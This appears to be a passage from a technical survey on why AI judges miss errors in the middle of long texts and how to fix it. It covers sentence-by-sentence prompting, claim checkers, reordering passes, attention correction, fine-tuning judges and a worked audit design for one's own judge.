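A user who splits texts therefore needs a judge with a very low false-alarm rate, or a second check of everything it flags.

### One sentence at a time, with the whole text in view

In Domhan and Zhu's focus sentence prompting, the judge sees the whole document in each request but checks only one sentence. This made its error counts steadier across text lengths. The judge can use the rest of the document to work out, for example, whom a pronoun refers to, but Domhan and Zhu didn't test how well it catches errors that depend on distant context.

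All requests for one document begin with the same text, so the sentence under review comes after it, near the end of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues similarly repeated a maths problem at the end of a long input. Here, though, the judge gets every sentence in turn, so nobody has to know beforehand which one is wrong.

However, the improvement may have little to do with position, because the judge also has much less to do in each request and can't leave out errors to keep its list short. An experimenter could separate these causes by marking the sentence in its original place in the document instead of presenting it at the end. If the results stayed the same, the smaller task would be enough to explain the improvement.

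The main cost is repetition. An 8,000-token report with 300 sentences requires

$$300 \times 8{,}000 = 2.4 \text{ million}$$

input tokens, compared with 8,000 for a single reading. Prompt caching, which reuses the computation for an opening that many requests share, reduces the expense. The method also can't penalise the omission of a whole sentence, because no request asks about a sentence that isn't there.

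Simpler changes to the prompt didn't work. Domhan and Zhu gave the judge five worked examples about as long as the text under review, but on long inputs it reported only slightly more errors and still ranked translation systems less accurately. Asking for an explanation of each error made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku more accurate overall but didn't stop the decline with length. Asking for an overall quality score as well didn't stop it either.

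### Checking claim by claim

A claim checker breaks a text further into single factual statements. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes several such systems. In one, SAFE, a language model splits a response into individual facts, searches the web for evidence on each, decides whether the results support it, and combines the verdicts into a score. Another, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, so it skips opinions and advice. Some checkers also rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "she" and "there" in "She moved there in 1998" with the names of the person and place.

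The verification step should treat all parts of a text alike, because the model sees each claim without its surroundings. The extraction step might not. Let $e(p)$ be the chance that the checker extracts a false claim at position $p$, and $v$ the chance that it then rejects the claim. The detection rate is

$$d(p) = e(p) \times v.$$

If the checker extracts 95% of claims at the start of a text and 80% in the middle, and rejects 70% of the false claims it extracts, it detects 66.5% of errors at the start and 56% in the middle. Extracting claims sentence by sentence should reduce this difference. Extraction can also vary between passes, as Gemma 4's did.

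Sentence-by-sentence extraction is slow. In *VeriFastScore* (2025), VeriScore took an average of 104 seconds to check a response, with 83 spent extracting and verifying claims and the rest finding evidence. The paper introduces a system that took 23 seconds. It retrieves evidence for larger pieces of text, which also cut the cost of searches by 39%.

If the final score is the percentage of claims that are correct, every claim counts equally wherever it appears. But one false claim among 200 lowers the score by only half a percentage point, even if it is the report's main conclusion. A list of the rejected claims is more useful to a reader than the score.

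Claim checkers also miss changes in the order of events. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a test from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, the researchers shuffled them by a controlled amount, and the model wrote the shuffled events up as a smooth story. In one example, Mike's violence originally comes before the breakup and before Amy goes out with John. Each statement in the altered version is still true, but the outing now comes first and seems to have provoked the violence.

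Zheng and colleagues measured how often a checker scored a correct summary above a misleading one, where guessing would achieve 50%. FActScore, a claim checker running on GPT-4o-mini, reached 50.5%. The same model reached 64.2% when it compared the whole summary with its source. Accuracy with this whole-summary method fell from 68.8% for the most heavily shuffled stories to 58.6% for the most lightly shuffled, while FActScore stayed within about a point of guessing throughout. Reading the whole text was better but far from reliable, at least for this small 2024 model. The researchers also built a checker that verifies the order of events as well as the events themselves, and it beat the other claim checkers by more than 8 points.

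Checking each claim in a text also fails to catch omissions. A report on a drug could leave out its most dangerous side effect and still get a perfect score, because every claim it makes is correct. *Beyond Precision* (2026) therefore adds a second measure, the share of relevant facts from outside sources that the text includes, with more weight on the important ones. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) includes a simpler method, which asks a language model directly what is missing. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues that such additions are not enough, because a flat list of facts can't represent how the parts of an answer should be ordered and grouped.

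### Reordering the text between passes

If a judge misses more errors in the middle of a text, showing it the text several times with the sections in a different order each time can even out detection. For example, a judge might detect 80% of errors in the first third of a text, 50% in the middle third and 70% in the last. Over three passes with the thirds rotated, each error appears once in each position, so every error has the same average chance of detection per pass, about 67%.

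The benefit depends on how one combines the passes. The table assumes that the passes are independent and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a given harmless sentence.

| Rule for accepting a report | Errors detected | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, averaged over the three places | 67% | 10% |
| Flagged in at least one of three passes | 97% | 27% |
| Flagged in at least two of three passes | 75% | 3% |

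Real gains would be smaller, because an error that is hard to recognise in one order is usually hard to recognise in the others. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on a judge of long texts. The closest evidence comes from question answering, where moving the most relevant documents to the beginning or end of the prompt helped older models. But ranking documents by relevance requires a question, and a judge looking for unknown errors doesn't have one.

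Reordering can also create errors, which the judge could then report as the writer's. The shuffled stories of Zheng and colleagues consist of true events, yet the new order changes who seems to be at fault. A reordered proof may use a result before establishing it, and a reordered report may refer to "the method above" when the method now comes later. Rotation is reasonable for a collection of independent product reviews, but an argument or a story needs to stay in order, with the passage under review repeated at the end of the prompt.

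### Correcting the attention weights

A more direct approach is to change how the model distributes its attention. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, did this for question answering with two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Tulu-2-7B. They assumed that the attention a document receives is roughly the sum of its relevance and a bonus for its position:

$$\text{attention}(\text{document}, k) = \text{relevance}(\text{document}) + \text{bias}(k),$$

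where $k$ is the document's place in the prompt. To estimate the bias, they put the same dummy document in each place and measured how much attention it received. Subtracting this from a real document's attention leaves an estimate of its relevance.

Suppose the first document receives 0.30 units of attention and the tenth receives 0.12, while the dummy receives 0.28 in first place and 0.05 in tenth. Subtracting the dummy's attention gives corrected values of 0.02 and 0.07, so the tenth document is more relevant. The method then rescales the model's attention to follow the corrected values, keeping the total unchanged.

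When the right one was in the middle of 20 documents, it ranked in the top three by raw attention only 21% of the time, but by corrected attention 68% of the time. Accuracy rose by 6 to 15 points for documents in the middle when the models answered questions with the rescaled attention. The correction requires an extra run of the model for each position and access to the model's internal weights, which companies don't provide for their proprietary models.

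Hsieh and colleagues reported results by the position of a document containing an answer. They didn't test judges or planted errors. Their method might not carry over to finding errors, because it strengthens passages that are relevant to a question, and a false date isn't obviously more relevant than a true one to the request "Find any errors". Even for question answering, the method is mostly of historical interest, since current large models do almost equally well at every position on this kind of test.

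### Training judges on long inputs

Training can make a judge less sensitive to length. Domhan and Zhu fine-tuned GPT-4o on 43,307 translations with errors marked by experts, in the same three lengths as their tests. Afterwards, it reported a more consistent number of errors across lengths and ranked translation systems accurately even on long inputs. Part of this consistency came from reporting fewer errors in the shorter inputs than other methods did. Even so, Domhan and Zhu prefer fine-tuning over focus-sentence prompting where possible, because it only has to be done once and the model can still penalise missing sentences.

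He and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on about 18,000 fragments of financial documents, just under half of which contained a planted error. The model's F1 score on their benchmark rose from 43.2% to 53.9%. F1 rose from 29.2% to 51.1% for contradictory statements, but only from 25.5% to 29.4% for conflicts between clauses. The training errors came from almost the same process as the test errors, so some of the gain may come from learning what these artificial errors look like. Neither study reported results by position after training.

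In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to judge answers based on up to 128,000 tokens of source material. The answers are much shorter, so this tests whether a judge can use long evidence, not whether it checks every part of a long answer.

The researchers train the judge in two stages. In the first, they pick out the passages that matter for judging an answer and have a strong model write a verdict using only those. They then surround the passages with irrelevant text to make a long input, and train the judge to give the same verdict. These verdicts are more reliable than those a strong model could produce by reading the whole input. In the second stage, several strong models score each answer separately, and the judge learns to prefer explanations that fit the scores most of them agree on over those that fit the outliers.

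The table shows how often two of the models picked the better of two answers, before and after both stages, by input length in thousands of tokens.

| Model | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 53.9% | 48.2% | 34.9% | 23.4% | 44.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 60.3% | 51.8% | 55.5% | 53.3% | 64.7% | 87.0% |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B, before | 65.4% | 55.0% | 27.4% | 16.8% | 19.0% | 0.8% |
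| Con-J-Qwen2-7B, after | 65.4% | 55.4% | 54.8% | 48.2% | 52.6% | 73.9% |

Guessing would score 50%, so poor judgement alone can't explain a score of 0.8%. Tang and colleagues attribute such scores to answers in the wrong format. Much of the improvement on long inputs may therefore come from learning to give a usable answer. The trained models still scored close to chance between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. Their high scores at 128,000 tokens are probably due in part to easier questions, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's score also rose, from 64.7% at 64,000 tokens to 80.9% at 128,000.

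Training took up to 36 hours per model on eight A100 GPUs. On a benchmark of short inputs, it hardly changed Con-J-Qwen2-7B's average score, but Qwen3-8B's average fell from 81.5% to 78.1%. An adapted version of the method raised the scores of two classifier reward models by only 2 to 3 points on the long benchmark.

Tang and colleagues also compared how much attention existing models gave each part of the input with how much that part influenced the output. The models gave too little attention to some influential passages and too much to irrelevant ones. This analysis helped motivate LongRM's training, but it doesn't show that the training corrected the problem. The paper reports results by length and task, not by the position of the important passages, so LongRM could still do worse when those passages are in the middle.

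Their first stage would be easy to adapt to position. A researcher could take a short passage with a known error and a reliable verdict, surround it with clean text, and place it equally often at the start, middle and end. The judge would then not be rewarded for neglecting any part of the text.

### An audit for one's own judge

Because published results vary so much between tasks, a user who relies on a judge should test it on the kind of text it normally grades. One workable design uses 200 reports. For each report, the user writes a correct sentence that would make sense anywhere in it, and a faulty version of the same sentence. For example, the correct version could be "The survey closed on April 30" and the faulty one "The survey closed on April 31". The correct version is the matched control.

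A judge can recognise an impossible date without outside evidence, so a missing source can't explain why it missed one. The user should also include subtler mistakes, in case the judge catches every obvious one. The prompt should give the facts needed to recognise these subtler mistakes, in the same place each time. A trial on 20 reports will show which errors the judge always or never catches, and the user can replace those.

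Next, the user cuts each report to three lengths, for example 1,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, by removing sections that the test sentence doesn't depend on. The sentence goes near the start, in the middle and near the end of each version. This gives

$$200 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 = 3{,}600$$

texts to judge, with a total of 15.6 million tokens. If that is too expensive, it is better to drop a length than to drop the controls.

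The judge should run with the same model version, instructions and scoring scale as in normal use. If the judge compares two answers, the user should run both orders. The user should also repeat some of the verdicts to see how often they change by chance. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026), which audited judges of answers rather than long texts, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge 60 answers twice, and two verdicts changed. The judge also passed all 19 positive and all 20 negative controls. Twenty controls are enough to catch a broken setup but too few to measure a false-alarm rate, because a judge with a 10% rate would still pass all 20 about 12% of the time.

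The results belong in a table with one cell for each combination of text length and position. In this invented example, each cell gives the share of faulty sentences that the judge flagged minus the share of correct sentences that it flagged.

| Length | Start | Middle | End | Middle deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 72% − 6% = 66 | 70% − 5% = 65 | 71% − 6% = 65 | 0.5 points |
| 4,000 tokens | 68% − 7% = 61 | 58% − 6% = 52 | 66% − 6% = 60 | 8.5 points |
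| 8,000 tokens | 64% − 8% = 56 | 40% − 5% = 35 | 61% − 7% = 54 | 20 points |

This judge checks short texts evenly but neglects the middle of long ones, so splitting the reports into chunks of about 1,000 tokens is worth trying. If it neglected the middle just as much at 1,000 tokens, chunks of that size probably wouldn't help, and checking one sentence at a time would be better. With 200 reports, a 10-point gap between two positions will usually be distinguishable from chance, but a 3-point gap won't.

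If the judge gives scores, the user should also tabulate the average penalty for an error at each position. If the judge lists an error equally often wherever it appears but deducts less for it in the middle, the user doesn't need to split the text, and can instead have the judge list the errors and then calculate the score with a fixed rule.

After choosing a remedy, the user should run the audit again with it in place and add two kinds of flaw that a single faulty sentence can't represent. One is a pair of contradictory statements, placed close together in some versions and far apart in others. The other is a missing section. A judge that reads in chunks could improve in every cell of the table and still get worse at detecting both of these flaws.
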